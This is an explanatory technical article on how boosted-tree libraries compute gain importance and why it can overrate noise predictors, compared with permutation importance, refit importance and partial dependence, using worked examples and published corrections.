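# Gain importance in boosted trees and what it says about forecasts, compared with permutation importance and partial dependence

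## What is a boosted tree model, and what can it mean for a predictor to be important?

A boosted tree model predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Analysts in medicine, finance and climate science fit such models to tables of data in which each row is an observation (a patient, a house, a month) and each column is a variable. The software usually also reports an importance score for each predictor, or input variable (many sources say "feature"). Whether these scores rank predictors by how much they matter depends on what "matter" means, and the usual score has a narrower meaning than its name suggests.

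### Trees and boosting

A regression tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests. In a tree that forecasts next month's inflation, the first test might be whether inflation this month is above 3%. Each test, called a split, divides the observations in two by comparing one predictor with a threshold. An observation passes from split to split until it reaches a leaf, where the tests end. Its prediction is the average outcome of the training observations that landed in that leaf. The forecast therefore moves in steps, and a predictor that changes without crossing a threshold has no effect on it.

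To grow the tree, the software searches all predictors and thresholds for the split that most reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error. With squared error, a common choice, a forecast of 2.5% for a month that turned out at 4% has a loss of 1.5², or 2.25. The software then repeats the search within each of the two groups created by the split.

A tree with four leaves can produce only four different forecasts, which is crude. Boosting adds further trees one at a time and fits each of them to the errors that the earlier trees left. In the version that Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, worked out for squared error, the model starts from the average outcome, F₀. At every round the software subtracts the current prediction from each actual outcome, fits a small tree hₘ to these differences (the residuals), and adds a fraction of that tree to the model:

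Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν · hₘ(x)

Here x is the set of predictor values and ν, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose average inflation is 2.5% and one month had 4%, so its residual is 1.5. If the first tree puts this month in a leaf where residuals average 1.2, and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction rises from 2.5 to 2.62. The second tree then fits the remaining residual of 1.38. For other kinds of loss, the trees fit the negative gradient of the loss instead of the residual, which is why the method is called gradient boosting.

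### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Adding trees nearly always lowers the in-sample loss, which is computed on the training data. Eventually, though, the new trees mostly fit noise in the training data, and predictions for other observations get worse. This is called overfitting, and it shows up only in the out-of-sample loss, which is computed on data not used in training.

Friedman simulated the effect of the learning rate with ten predictors, 5,000 training observations and 10,000 separate observations for testing. With a learning rate of 1, the best model had 15 trees, and its average error was 48% of the error from predicting one constant for every observation. With a learning rate of 0.06, the best model had 326 trees, and its error was 32% of that baseline. Friedman admitted that it was unclear why smaller steps helped.

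Testing forecasts takes more care because the order of the observations matters. Setting aside random rows, the simplest way to get out-of-sample data, may put March and May of a monthly inflation series in the training data and April in the test. If inflation means the change in prices over twelve months, the April figure shares eleven of its twelve monthly price changes with March, so the test is far easier than forecasting. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) makes the general point that random splits of time-ordered data may measure interpolation, while many forecasting aims require tests that run forward in time.

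The standard remedy is walk-forward evaluation, in which the analyst trains the model on data up to a cut-off, forecasts the next period, moves the cut-off forward and repeats. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), the exchange-rate model starts with 95 months of training data and forecasts the next 18 months one at a time, with a refit each month on data up to the month before. The training window can expand, as it does there, or roll, dropping the oldest months as new ones arrive. According to *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), a rolling window uses less training data but is more robust when relationships drift. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that forecasters widely regard repeated forward tests of this kind as best practice.

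How much a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares scores from random splits and walk-forward evaluation, with an extra control for the smaller training sets that walk-forward evaluation starts from. The two scores agreed on foreign-exchange data, presumably because past prices are so little help in predicting later ones. Inflation is much more persistent, so agreement on inflation data would be surprising.

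### Five questions behind one word

Loh and Zhou (2021), in *Variable Importance Scores*, call importance "an ill-defined concept". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat it as several questions that can have different answers on the same data. It helps forecasters to distinguish five such questions.

| Question about a predictor | How to answer it | Usual tool |
|---|---|---|
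| How much did it help to fit the training data? | Add up the reductions in training loss from all splits on it | Gain importance |
| How far do the fitted model's predictions move with it? | Change its value, keep the model, compare predictions | Partial dependence |
| How much does the model's accuracy on new data depend on it? | Shuffle its values in new data, keep the model, compare losses | Permutation importance |
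| How much accuracy would a model retrained without it lose? | Train with and without it, compare losses on new data | Refit importance |
| What would happen to the outcome if someone changed it? | Run an experiment, or argue from causal assumptions | None of the above |

Permutation importance and refit importance both compare two losses, but only refit importance allows the model to adapt to the predictor's absence. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls importance without adaptation "model reliance". A reliance of 2 means that scrambling the predictor's values doubles the loss of one particular model. Refit importance, according to the description that accompanies the R package *xplainfi* (2026), requires fitting the model twice, once with the predictor and once without, so the second model can compensate by using the remaining predictors. *Understanding Global Feature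 Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) makes a related distinction between the predictive power that one model derives from a set of predictors and the most that any model could derive from them.

The answers can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster trains a boosted model on twenty years of monthly inflation data with a dozen predictors, including wage growth, freight costs, crude oil and petrol prices, the central bank's interest rate, consumer spending, and a survey asking firms whether they plan to raise prices.

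The trees often split on wage growth, which greatly improved their fit to the training data. But all those splits have thresholds below 4%, so if wages are now growing at 6%, a rise to 7% does not change any forecast.

A predictor can change a model's forecasts a great deal without making them more accurate, and can even make them worse. Freight costs rose sharply along with inflation during two of the training years, and the trees learned the link. If the link disappears after the cut-off, the forecasts still vary with freight costs but are no more accurate for it, so shuffling the freight column barely changes the out-of-sample loss. If the link reverses, shuffling the column lowers the loss.

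Crude oil and petrol prices rise and fall together, and the trees use both. Shuffling the oil price makes the forecasts worse because this model relies on it. A model trained without the oil price, though, would split on the petrol price instead and might forecast just as well.

The survey of firms could score well on every measure of predictive importance: its gain, how far it moves the forecasts, and how much accuracy falls when it is shuffled or when the model is retrained without it. Yet paying firms to change their answers would not change prices. The interest rate may be the opposite case. Suppose it affects inflation only through consumer spending, which is already among the predictors. Raskutti and colleagues work through the general form of this structure, a chain in which X changes M and M changes Y. Changing X changes Y, but X adds no predictive information to a model that already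 has M. So a policy lever with a real effect on inflation can rank near the bottom on every predictive measure.

These gaps also appear in real data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) predicted daily bicycle rentals from 12 predictors over 731 days. They used a random forest, which averages many trees grown separately on random resamples of the data, whereas boosting builds trees in sequence. The forest explained 90% of the variance in test data. Permutation and refit importance both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six predictors, but ordered them differently. The model was the same and it was accurate, so the orders differ because the two methods measure different things.

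Loh and Zhou compared how 12 methods ranked 20 predictors of death among 31,461 hospital patients with COVID-19. Seven of the methods had age group, kidney disease and a general index of other illnesses in their top three, but the rankings below that varied a lot. Chronic lung disease, a statistically significant predictor in an earlier regression study of these patients, was not in any method's top ten. This comparison is weaker evidence on the meaning of importance than the bicycle data because the 12 methods also fit different models, which must explain some of the variation.

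### Where the scores come from

The oldest of these scores, introduced by Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1984) in *Classification and Regression Trees*, measures how much a predictor's splits improve the fit. The score also gives credit for surrogate splits, which use another predictor to reproduce a tree's split as closely as possible. A predictor could therefore score even when the tree kept splitting on a closely related one instead.

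Permutation importance dates from 2001, when Breiman, in *Random Forests*, shuffled each predictor in the observations that a given tree had not seen in training and recorded the rise in the error rate. His first data set, a set of diabetes records, showed that shuffling and retraining can rank predictors differently. Shuffling ranked variable 2 as by far the most important and variable 8 as second. A forest that used variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of test cases. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which had ranked lower, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. Oil and petrol overlap in the same way. His test is related to refit importance, but it adds a predictor to a one-variable model, whereas refit importance removes one from the full model.

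Friedman's boosting paper, also from 2001, extended the split-based score to boosted trees and, in doing so, combined two of the five questions. Friedman first defined a predictor's importance by its influence on the variation of the model's predictions, using the slope of the prediction with respect to that predictor. Trees predict in steps, so this slope does not strictly exist. Friedman substituted the 1984 measure, the improvement in training error from each predictor's splits, and averaged it over all the trees. He left out the surrogates, reasoning that many trees give every predictor many chances to split. He wrote that the motivation for this substitution was "based purely on heuristic arguments". He checked the score in one simulation, where it ranked the predictors correctly in all ten trials, but the outcome was linear and the ten predictors were uncorrelated, which monthly economic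 series seldom are.

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, note that analysts frequently use gain importance to explain how much a predictor influences a model's predictions, although it adds up reductions in training loss. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that split-based importance does not measure any single kind of relevance, because it mixes a predictor's own association with the outcome, its overlap with other predictors and the effects of how the algorithm grows trees. Friedman's paper introduced partial dependence, which describes the predictions directly by giving the model's average prediction as one predictor is set to each of its values in turn.

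## How is gain importance computed, and what do the numbers mean?

Gain importance is a by-product of training. For each predictor, it adds up the loss reductions that the software calculated when it chose splits on that predictor.

### The gain of one split

Within a leaf, a new tree adds the same number, w, to every current prediction. To find the best w, the software takes two quantities for each observation: the slope g of the loss at the current prediction, and its curvature h (the first and second derivatives). Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind the boosting library of that name, use these to approximate how the loss changes:

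change in one observation's loss ≈ g·w + ½·h·w²

Let G be the sum of the slopes in the leaf and H the sum of the curvatures. Then

change in the leaf's loss ≈ G·w + ½·H·w²

This is a parabola in w. Its lowest point is at w = −G/H, where the loss has fallen by ½·G²/H. A split replaces one leaf with two, and each gets its own best value. The gain is what the left and right leaves achieve together, minus what the undivided node could have achieved:

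gain = ½·[Gₗ²/Hₗ + Gᵣ²/Hᵣ − G²/H]

Zhang and colleagues write the same quantity as the parent's loss minus the losses of its two children. This difference is never negative, even for a useless predictor, because using the parent's value in both children would leave the total loss unchanged.

With squared error, (y − F)², the slope is 2(F − y) and the curvature is always 2. The best leaf value is the average residual, and the formula is exact because the loss is a parabola. For other losses, the formula is slightly off. Suppose a model gives each of ten borrowers a 50% chance of repaying, and eight of them repay. With logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, G is −3 and H is 2.5. The formula gives a leaf value of 1.2 and a loss reduction of 1.80, but the true reduction at that value is 1.90.

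### A model with two trees

Consider an example with six observations and two predictors, A and B, that each equal 0 or 1. Predictor A separates the low outcomes from the high ones. Predictor B is noise and equals 1 for observations 3 and 6. Each tree has a single split, the learning rate is 1, and the model starts from the average outcome, 5.

| Observation | Outcome | A | B | Prediction after tree 1 | Prediction after tree 2 |
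|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

At the start, the squared errors add up to 58. For the first three observations the slopes are 8, 6 and 4, so G is 18 and H is 6. For the last three, G is −18 and H is 6. Over all six observations the slopes cancel out. A split on A therefore has leaf values of −3 and +3 and a gain of

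½·[18²/6 + 18²/6 − 0] = 54

A split on B would gain only 3, so the first tree uses A, and the total squared error falls from 58 to 4.

A second split on A would gain nothing, because the residuals now average zero in both halves. B still has something to offer. Observations 3 and 6 both have a residual of +1, which gives G = −4, H = 4 and a leaf value of +1. The other four have residuals of −1, 0, −1 and 0, which gives G = 4, H = 8 and a leaf value of −0.5. The gain is

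½·[4²/4 + 4²/8 − 0] = 3

and the squared error falls from 4 to 1.

Over the two trees, A has a gain importance of 54 and B has 3, so B gets 3/57, or about 5%, of the total for fitting noise.

The whole gain of a split is credited to the predictor used in that split, even when an earlier split on another predictor made the gain possible. Suppose an outcome is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. In balanced data, splitting on the first switch gains nothing, because the average outcome is ½ on both sides. If a slight imbalance leads the tree to make this split anyway, splits on the second switch then remove nearly all the error. The second switch gets nearly all the gain, although the two matter equally. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, training can fail in some edge cases because the software considers only one predictor at a time.

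### Penalties and the learning rate

XGBoost also penalises complexity. Its training objective adds a charge γ for every leaf and a charge of ½·λ·w² for a leaf with value w. The best leaf value becomes −G/(H + λ), which is closer to zero, and the gain becomes

gain = ½·[Gₗ²/(Hₗ + λ) + Gᵣ²/(Hᵣ + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

λ has the strongest effect in leaves with few observations, where H is small. With λ = 1, A's leaf values in the example shrink from ±3 to ±2.57 and its gain falls to 46.3. The squared error falls by 52.9, which is 6.6 more than the gain because the gain also subtracts the penalty on the leaf values. So with this penalty, gain no longer equals the reduction in training loss. γ sets a minimum gain for each split. With λ = 0 and γ = 5, the split on B is not made, so A has all of the importance.

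The learning rate creates a larger gap between gain and the actual drop in error. In Chen and Guestrin's method, the software chooses the split and calculates its gain using the full leaf value, then multiplies that value by the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the default in LightGBM and scikit-learn, the first tree in the example moves the predictions by 0.3 instead of 3. The squared error falls by about 10, but the gain recorded for A is still 54. The next 13 trees also split on A, with shrinking gains, and the first split on B comes in tree 15. By then, A's gains add up to 269, although the squared error was only 58 at the start.

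The shares are more meaningful than the totals. With squared error, no penalty and a learning rate of 0.1, every split achieves the same 19% of its stated gain, so the overstatement cancels out in comparisons between predictors. The shares still depend on when training stops. B has no importance in a model with 14 trees and about 1% in a model with 15.

The size of the numbers also depends on how gain is scaled. The split-finding algorithm in Chen and Guestrin's paper leaves out the factor ½, which would turn the example's 54 and 3 into 108 and 6. Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of training observations, which would turn 54 and 3 into 9 and 0.5. B's share is 5% in each case.

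### Totals, averages and counts

Libraries use "importance" for several summaries of the same splits. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five: the total gain, the average gain per split, the number of splits (called "weight"), the total cover, and the average cover. Cover is roughly the number of training observations that pass through a split.

Suppose a model trained on 240 months of inflation data splits on consumer spending once, at the top of the first tree, with a gain of 60. It splits on the crude oil price 30 times, deep in later trees, where each split divides about 12 of the months and has a gain of 1.5.

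| Score | Consumer spending (1 split) | Crude oil price (30 splits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 60 | 45 |
| Average gain per split | 60 | 1.5 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 30 |
| Total cover | 240 | 360 |
| Average cover | 240 | 12 |

Consumer spending leads by a third on total gain and by a factor of 40 on average gain, while the oil price leads on the number of splits and on total cover. Of the five measures, only total gain adds up how much the splits on a predictor improved the fit. Average gain falls with each further small improvement, even though the predictor was useful again. The split count doesn't include the size of each improvement, so A and B tie at one split each in the two-tree example, although one of them is noise.

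CatBoost, another boosting library, computes its usual score from the finished trees. For every split, it compares the values of leaves that lie on opposite sides. CatBoost's *Feature importance* gives the contribution of a pair of leaves as

(v₁ − v̄)²·c₁ + (v₂ − v̄)²·c₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the leaf values, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of observations in the leaves, and v̄ is the weighted average of the two values. In the two-tree example, A scores 3·3² + 3·3² = 54 and B scores 2·1² + 4·0.5² = 3, the same as their gains. CatBoost then scales the scores to add up to 100, so A has 94.7 and B has 5.3. A split at the top of a tree gets credit from all the leaf pairs below it, and many small splits can add up, so the score behaves more like total gain than like a count. In deeper trees the two can differ, because gain depends on the averages in a node at the moment of the split and CatBoost's score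 depends on the final leaves.

CatBoost calls this score PredictionValuesChange and describes it as how much the prediction changes, on average, when the predictor changes. That description also fits partial dependence, but the score is not in units of the prediction. Moving A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 6, which cannot be calculated from A's score of 94.7.

A second CatBoost score, LossFunctionChange, estimates how much worse the model would be without the predictor. To save computation, CatBoost keeps the original trees instead of retraining, and averages over the leaves that the predictor separated. Without A, the squared error in the example rises from 1 to 55, and without B it rises from 1 to 4, so the differences are again 54 and 3. But CatBoost measures these differences with the loss function that the analyst chose for training. With root mean squared error, they are 2.62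 and 0.41, and B's share rises from 5% to 13% although the predictions are the same. This score needs a data set and can be negative. An analyst can compute it on new data, but if CatBoost has both training and validation data, it uses the training data.

### What the libraries report by default

The default "feature importance" is a different quantity in each library, and sometimes in different functions of the same library.

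| Library and function | Default score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, `get_score` | Number of splits |
| XGBoost, `plot_importance` | Number of splits |
| XGBoost, `feature_importances_` | Average gain per split |
| LightGBM, `feature_importances_` | Number of splits |
| CatBoost, `feature_importances_` | PredictionValuesChange, or LossFunctionChange for ranking losses |
| scikit-learn, `feature_importances_` | Reduction in impurity, another name for gain importance |

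XGBoost's defaults are the most confusing, because the chart and the stored scores of one model may use different measures and so rank its predictors differently, as happened with consumer spending and the oil price above. The default for `get_score` comes from XGBoost's current reference, and the default for the plot comes from Medial EarlySign's *xgboost.plotting Namespace Reference*, an outside company's listing of the source code. For `feature_importances_`, the current reference lists five options but no default. An older description, reproduced in Alibaba Cloud's *XGBRegressor( ).feature_importances_*, gives the default as "gain".

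XGBoost and LightGBM define "gain" differently. In XGBoost it means the average gain per split, and the sum is called "total_gain", whereas in LightGBM "gain" means the sum. LightGBM's default importance score is still the number of splits, according to its documentation for release 4.6.0.99. Its R function *lgb.importance* instead returns total gain, cover and split frequency together.

Lyashevska (2017) compared scikit-learn with the R package *gbm* in a question to the scikit-learn mailing list, *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*. The two models were fairly similar, but their importance plots were "rather distinct". Scaling is one possible reason. If a program scaled the gains within each tree to add up to 1 before averaging over trees, A and B would tie in the two-tree example, because each is the only predictor in its tree.

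### What the score leaves out

Gain doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the forecast, because the formula squares G. If A were coded in reverse, with 1 for the low outcomes, its leaf values would swap sides, but its gain would still be 54.

A forecaster also cannot translate gain into forecast error. Gain is measured in squared error summed over the training data, so measuring the outcome in tenths of a percentage point instead of whole points multiplies it by 100, and duplicating every row doubles it. A 5% share of gain does not mean that forecasts would be 5% worse without the predictor.

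The usual importance chart also has no margin of error. B gained 3 because it happened to mark two observations with a residual of +1. A noise predictor could have marked any of 15 pairs, and after the split on A, 13 of them would have gained 0.75 or nothing. The single score of 3 does not show this spread. Scikit-learn's *Gradient Boosting regression*, a worked example with 500 trees and data on diabetes patients, plots gain next to permutation importance on held-out data. The two methods rank the same two predictors highest, but in opposite orders. Below the top three, the permutation scores have error bars that overlap zero, while the gain chart has no error bars.

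For forecasting, the most serious omission is new data, because every G and H is computed from the training data. In the example, the adjustments of +1 and −0.5 for B lower the squared error on the training data by 3, or 0.5 per observation. Suppose B also equals 1 in a third of new observations but is unrelated to their outcomes. The same adjustments then raise the expected squared error by 0.5 per observation. B makes the forecasts worse by as much as it seemed to improve them, yet its gain importance is still positive.

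Gain importance is useful as a record of training. It takes almost no extra computation, since the software already computes the gains to choose its splits. It shows which predictors the trees used most to fit the data and which they never used. XGBoost's `get_score` omits unused predictors, so the analyst has to find them by comparing its list with the data's columns. This record can expose mistakes. If a monthly inflation model gets 90% of its total gain from one column, the analyst should check whether that column contains figures published after the forecast date. If a predictor that ought to matter has no splits, the column may be empty or in the wrong format, or another predictor may carry the same information.

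## Why can a useless predictor receive high gain?

In the six-observation example, B was noise and still received 5% of the gain. In larger models, a useless predictor can receive far more and outrank useful ones. One reason is that the software measures a split's gain on the same data it used to set the leaf values, so the gain is positive on average even if the predictor is unrelated to the outcome. The other is that the software keeps the best threshold it can find, and a predictor with many distinct values offers more thresholds to choose from.

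### A random split has positive gain

Without penalties, the gain of a split cannot be negative. Zhang and colleagues add that it is zero only if Gₗ/Hₗ equals Gᵣ/Hᵣ, so that both leaves have exactly the same best value. With real data this almost never happens. (XGBoost's penalties λ and γ can push the formula below zero for weak splits.)

To see how large the undeserved gain is, take squared error and a split that someone fixed before seeing the outcomes. The predictor is unrelated to the outcome, so the residuals have the same true mean μ and variance σ² on both sides. For squared error, a node's ½·G²/H is the number of observations, m, times the square of their average residual. That average misses μ by chance, and its square is μ² + σ²/m on average. The node's expected score is therefore mμ² + σ², and the expected gain is

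(mₗμ² + σ²) + (mᵣμ² + σ²) − (mμ² + σ²) = σ²

Each of the two child nodes adds σ² to the gain and the parent node subtracts σ², leaving a net gain of σ². Zhang and colleagues write this as σ²/(2n) because they halve the squared error and divide it by n, the number of training observations.

The same holds for the six observations. After the split on A, the residuals have a sample variance of 0.8. A noise predictor like B could mark any of 15 pairs. Splitting on the marked pair gives a gain of 3 for two of them, 0.75 for eight and zero for five, so the average gain is also 0.8.

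This undeserved gain does not shrink as nodes get smaller. Splitting a node of 12 months produces as much of it as splitting a node of 240 months, if the residuals vary equally in both. The gain from a real effect does grow with the number of observations, so noise accounts for a larger share of the gain deep in the trees, where nodes have fewer observations.

### The search favours predictors with many values

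In practice, the software tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest gain. A noise predictor C with a different value for each of the six observations has five possible thresholds, where B had one. The gain from C's best threshold averages 1.75 over all the orders in which C could arrange the residuals, more than twice B's average, and is never less than 0.75.

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) compare choosing the best of many possible splits to running many statistical tests and reporting the best one. The problem is worse for predictors with unordered categories, because a tree can put any group of categories on one side of the split. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven, and ten allow 511.

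More data does not help. Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just add noise* that if no predictor is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous predictor rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows. A continuous predictor has more possible thresholds in a larger sample, while the number of ways to group a fixed set of categories stays the same.

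They also work out a case in which both predictors affect the outcome. The outcome is X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z is either −1 or 1, and all three parts have a variance of 1. Fully grown trees give X two-thirds of the gain and Z one-third, although the two contribute equally to the outcome. Once a tree has split on Z, Z is constant within each branch, so all later splits there, including those that fit the noise, have to use X.

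Li and Melikechi show that continuous predictors have equal expected shares of gain if they are interchangeable and unrelated to the outcome. So a forecaster whose predictors are all continuous economic series has less reason to worry about ranking bias between different kinds of predictor, although noise still inflates the scores. A model that mixes such series with a yes-or-no recession indicator is more exposed to this bias.

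Zhang and colleagues simulated a small version of the problem. The outcome was

y = 0.1·X₁ + ε

with X₁ binary and ε random noise with a variance of 1. They added two irrelevant predictors: X₂, with six equally likely categories, and X₃, which was continuous. Over 1,000 repetitions, gain importance put both X₂ and X₃ above X₁. The signal was very weak, however. If X₁ is 0 and 1 equally often, it explains only about 0.25% of the variance in y.

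In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker (2019) tested how strong a binary predictor must be for gain to rank it first. They used random forests, 1,000 observations and four noise predictors, one continuous and three with 4, 10 and 20 categories. The binary predictor ranked first only once its coefficient exceeded 0.6. At that strength it explains about 8% of the variance, so gain can rank noise above a predictor that many forecasters would want to keep.

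### Evidence from random forests and boosted trees

According to Zhou and Hooker, Breiman and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in 1984. Strobl and colleagues measured it in random forests, using 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 120 observations and a yes-or-no outcome. One predictor was continuous and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the predictors was informative, gain strongly favoured the continuous one and those with many categories. They then made the binary predictor informative, so that the probability of a "yes" was 30% at one value and 70% at the other. Its average gain rose only slightly, and it still did not stand out from the other predictors.

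Part of the bias in that study came from the forests' resampling. Drawing observations with replacement repeats some and omits others, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for predictors with many categories. Boosting does not usually sample with replacement, so results from forests do not fully apply to it.

Tree depth matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, derived an upper limit on the expected gain of all noise predictors in a tree. The limit is proportional to

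d·log(np)/m

where d is the tree's maximum depth, n the number of observations, p the number of predictors and m now the smallest number of observations allowed in a leaf. Zhou and Hooker saw the effect in a test with one informative binary predictor and nine noise predictors. In regression forests of depth 3, gain gave the informative one an average rank of 3.7. At depth 10 it came last in all 100 repetitions. Boosted trees are usually shallow, which helps, but boosting repeats the search in every new tree.

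Adler and Painsky (2022), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, simulated data sets that each had 6,000 observations, a continuous predictor and four categorical ones with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They fitted boosted models with 100 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. When the outcome was purely random, the predictors with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the gain in both LightGBM and a plain version of Friedman's method.

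Adler and Painsky then made the 10-category predictor informative by setting the probability of a "yes" to 70% in half of its categories and 30% in the others. This is a strong signal. The other four predictors were still noise, so ideally the informative predictor would have received all the credit.

| Method | Share of importance given to the only informative predictor |
|---|---|
| Plain boosting | 37% |
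| LightGBM | 42% |
| CatBoost (its default score) | 91% |
| Adler and Painsky's cross-validated boosting | 99.5% |

CatBoost probably does better because it replaces each category with a number based on average outcomes, so its trees cannot regroup the categories freely at every split.

Real data sets show the same pattern. Adler and Painsky used 22 categorical predictors to predict clicks in a sample of 30,000 observations from the advertising company Criteo. Plain boosting gave nearly all the gain to the device's internet address, which had 25,573 different values. Yet the model's log-loss (the logistic loss, averaged over observations) was 0.915 in cross-validation. Half of the sampled observations were clicks, so a constant forecast of 50% would have had a lower, and therefore better, log-loss of 0.693.

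### Scoring the splits on separate data

Zhou and Hooker point out that, with squared error, recomputing the gain of each split on unseen data while keeping the trees unchanged over-corrects. B's split improves the training error by 0.5 per observation and is expected to worsen the error on new data by the same amount, so B would get a negative score instead of zero. For regression forests, Zhou and Hooker add the gain on the training data to the gain on new data, which makes the expected score zero.

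They also tried their corrections on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary gain ranked an added column of random numbers third out of 14 predictors. After correction, the column's score was close to zero. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, had earlier developed a correction for random forests that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary score.

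Zhou and Hooker's proof for regression relies on squared error, and boosting often uses other losses. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a score, unbiased gain, from the slopes and curvatures that boosting already uses. In the ordinary formula, each node contributes G²/H, which is G times G/H. Unbiased gain keeps the first factor and estimates the second on validation data:

1. Train the model as usual and record G for every node.
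2. Send the validation observations down the trees. At each split, count how many go left and how many go right, and let k be the smaller number.
3. Draw k validation observations at random from the left child, k from the right child and k from the parent. In each sample, add up the slopes (G′) and the curvatures (H′).
4. Compute the gain as ½·[Gₗ·(G′ₗ/H′ₗ) + Gᵣ·(G′ᵣ/H′ᵣ) − G·(G′/H′)], and add up the gains of each predictor's splits.

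If the predictor is unrelated to the outcome, the ratio G′/H′ has the same expected value, r, in all three nodes. The expected gain is then ½·r·(Gₗ + Gᵣ − G), which is zero because the two children's slopes add up to the parent's. This holds however many thresholds the software searched, because the search didn't use the validation data. For B, Gₗ and Gᵣ are 4 and −4, so any average residual that both groups share cancels out.

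The samples need equal sizes because the expected value of a ratio depends on the number of cases in it. Suppose half the borrowers in a node have a forecast of 50% and half a forecast of 90%, and all of them repay. Under logistic loss their slopes are −0.5 and −0.1, and their curvatures are 0.25 and 0.09. In a sample of one borrower, G′/H′ is either −2 or −1.11, which averages −1.56. In a large sample it is close to −0.30/0.17, or −1.76. If the left child's ratio came from three borrowers and the right child's from 300, the two would differ on average even for a useless predictor. With squared error the curvature is constant, so sample size does not affect the expected ratio. Equal samples add noise, because if only 3 of 500 validation cases go left, the method uses only 3 cases from each child.

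In the simulation with X₁, X₂ and X₃, unbiased gain ranked X₁ first and gave the other two scores that averaged about zero. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well it selects predictors, using 14 classification data sets with more than 30 predictors each. They kept the top 10%, 20% or 30% of predictors by each of four scores, trained a new model on those and measured its accuracy on test data. Unbiased gain had the best average rank, 1.43. Ordinary gain and permutation importance tied at 2.71, and SHAP, which divides each prediction among the predictors, came last at 3.14.

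Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, reached a similar repair, called TreeInner, by rewriting total gain. When an observation passes a split, the average prediction for its group changes, and the sum of these changes over a tree's splits on one predictor is that predictor's contribution to the tree's output. Li and colleagues had shown that gain in a forest can be written with such contributions. Sun extended the result to boosted trees, including those with the penalty λ:

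total gain = (1/ν) · sum over all trees and observations of (contribution × residual before the tree)

In the two-tree model ν is 1. A's contributions are −3 for the first three observations and +3 for the others, and the residuals before the first tree are −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4. The products add up to 54. For B, the contributions are −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the residuals are −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 1. The products add up to 3, so both sums match the gains from before.

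So a high gain means that a predictor's contributions align with the residuals. They necessarily align on the training data, because the software calculated them from those same residuals. TreeInner computes the sum on new data instead.

Sun tested this on simulated data with 50 predictors, of which five were relevant and had few distinct values. Each importance measure was judged by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen relevant predictor above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the outcome was numeric and the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, ordinary total gain had an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. TreeInner reached 0.64 and permutation importance on new data 0.55. In a second test, with genomic measurements as predictors, total gain scored 0.92 and TreeInner 0.96. How much TreeInner improves on total gain seems to depend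 on the mix of predictors and the strength of the signal.

TreeInner gives noise predictors negative scores on average. Small learning rates can explain this. At a rate of 0.1, the first split on B removes only a tenth of the noise pattern from the training residuals, so later trees split on B again in the same direction. The new data lack this pattern, so each split on B pushes their residuals the opposite way, and the later products are negative. This also affects unbiased gain, whose expected value for a noise predictor is exactly zero only until the model first splits on that predictor.

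Sun sees no harm in negative scores, because they separate noise from relevant predictors more clearly. That is a fair reason to use them for selecting predictors, but it also means that the size of a negative score is a poor measure of how much damage a predictor does. Researchers are still working on the bias. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a score that penalises predictors with unstable importance, but does not claim to remove the bias completely.

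### Choosing the predictor on separate data

Correcting the importance scores leaves the model's splits on noise in place. Other repairs change how the model is trained. Adler and Painsky's version of boosting divides the observations in a node into five parts. For each predictor, the software finds the best split on four parts and measures its error on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on every part. It chooses the predictor with the lowest average error, then uses all the observations in the node to set the threshold. If the best predictor does no better than leaving the node unsplit, the branch ends. A column of unique identifiers no longer has an advantage, because the identifiers in the fifth part never occur in the other four.

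The gain of each chosen split still comes from the training data, so it is too high, but far fewer noise predictors get into the trees. With fixed settings, accuracy was about the same as LightGBM's, and the cross-validated version had the lower error on four of ten data sets.

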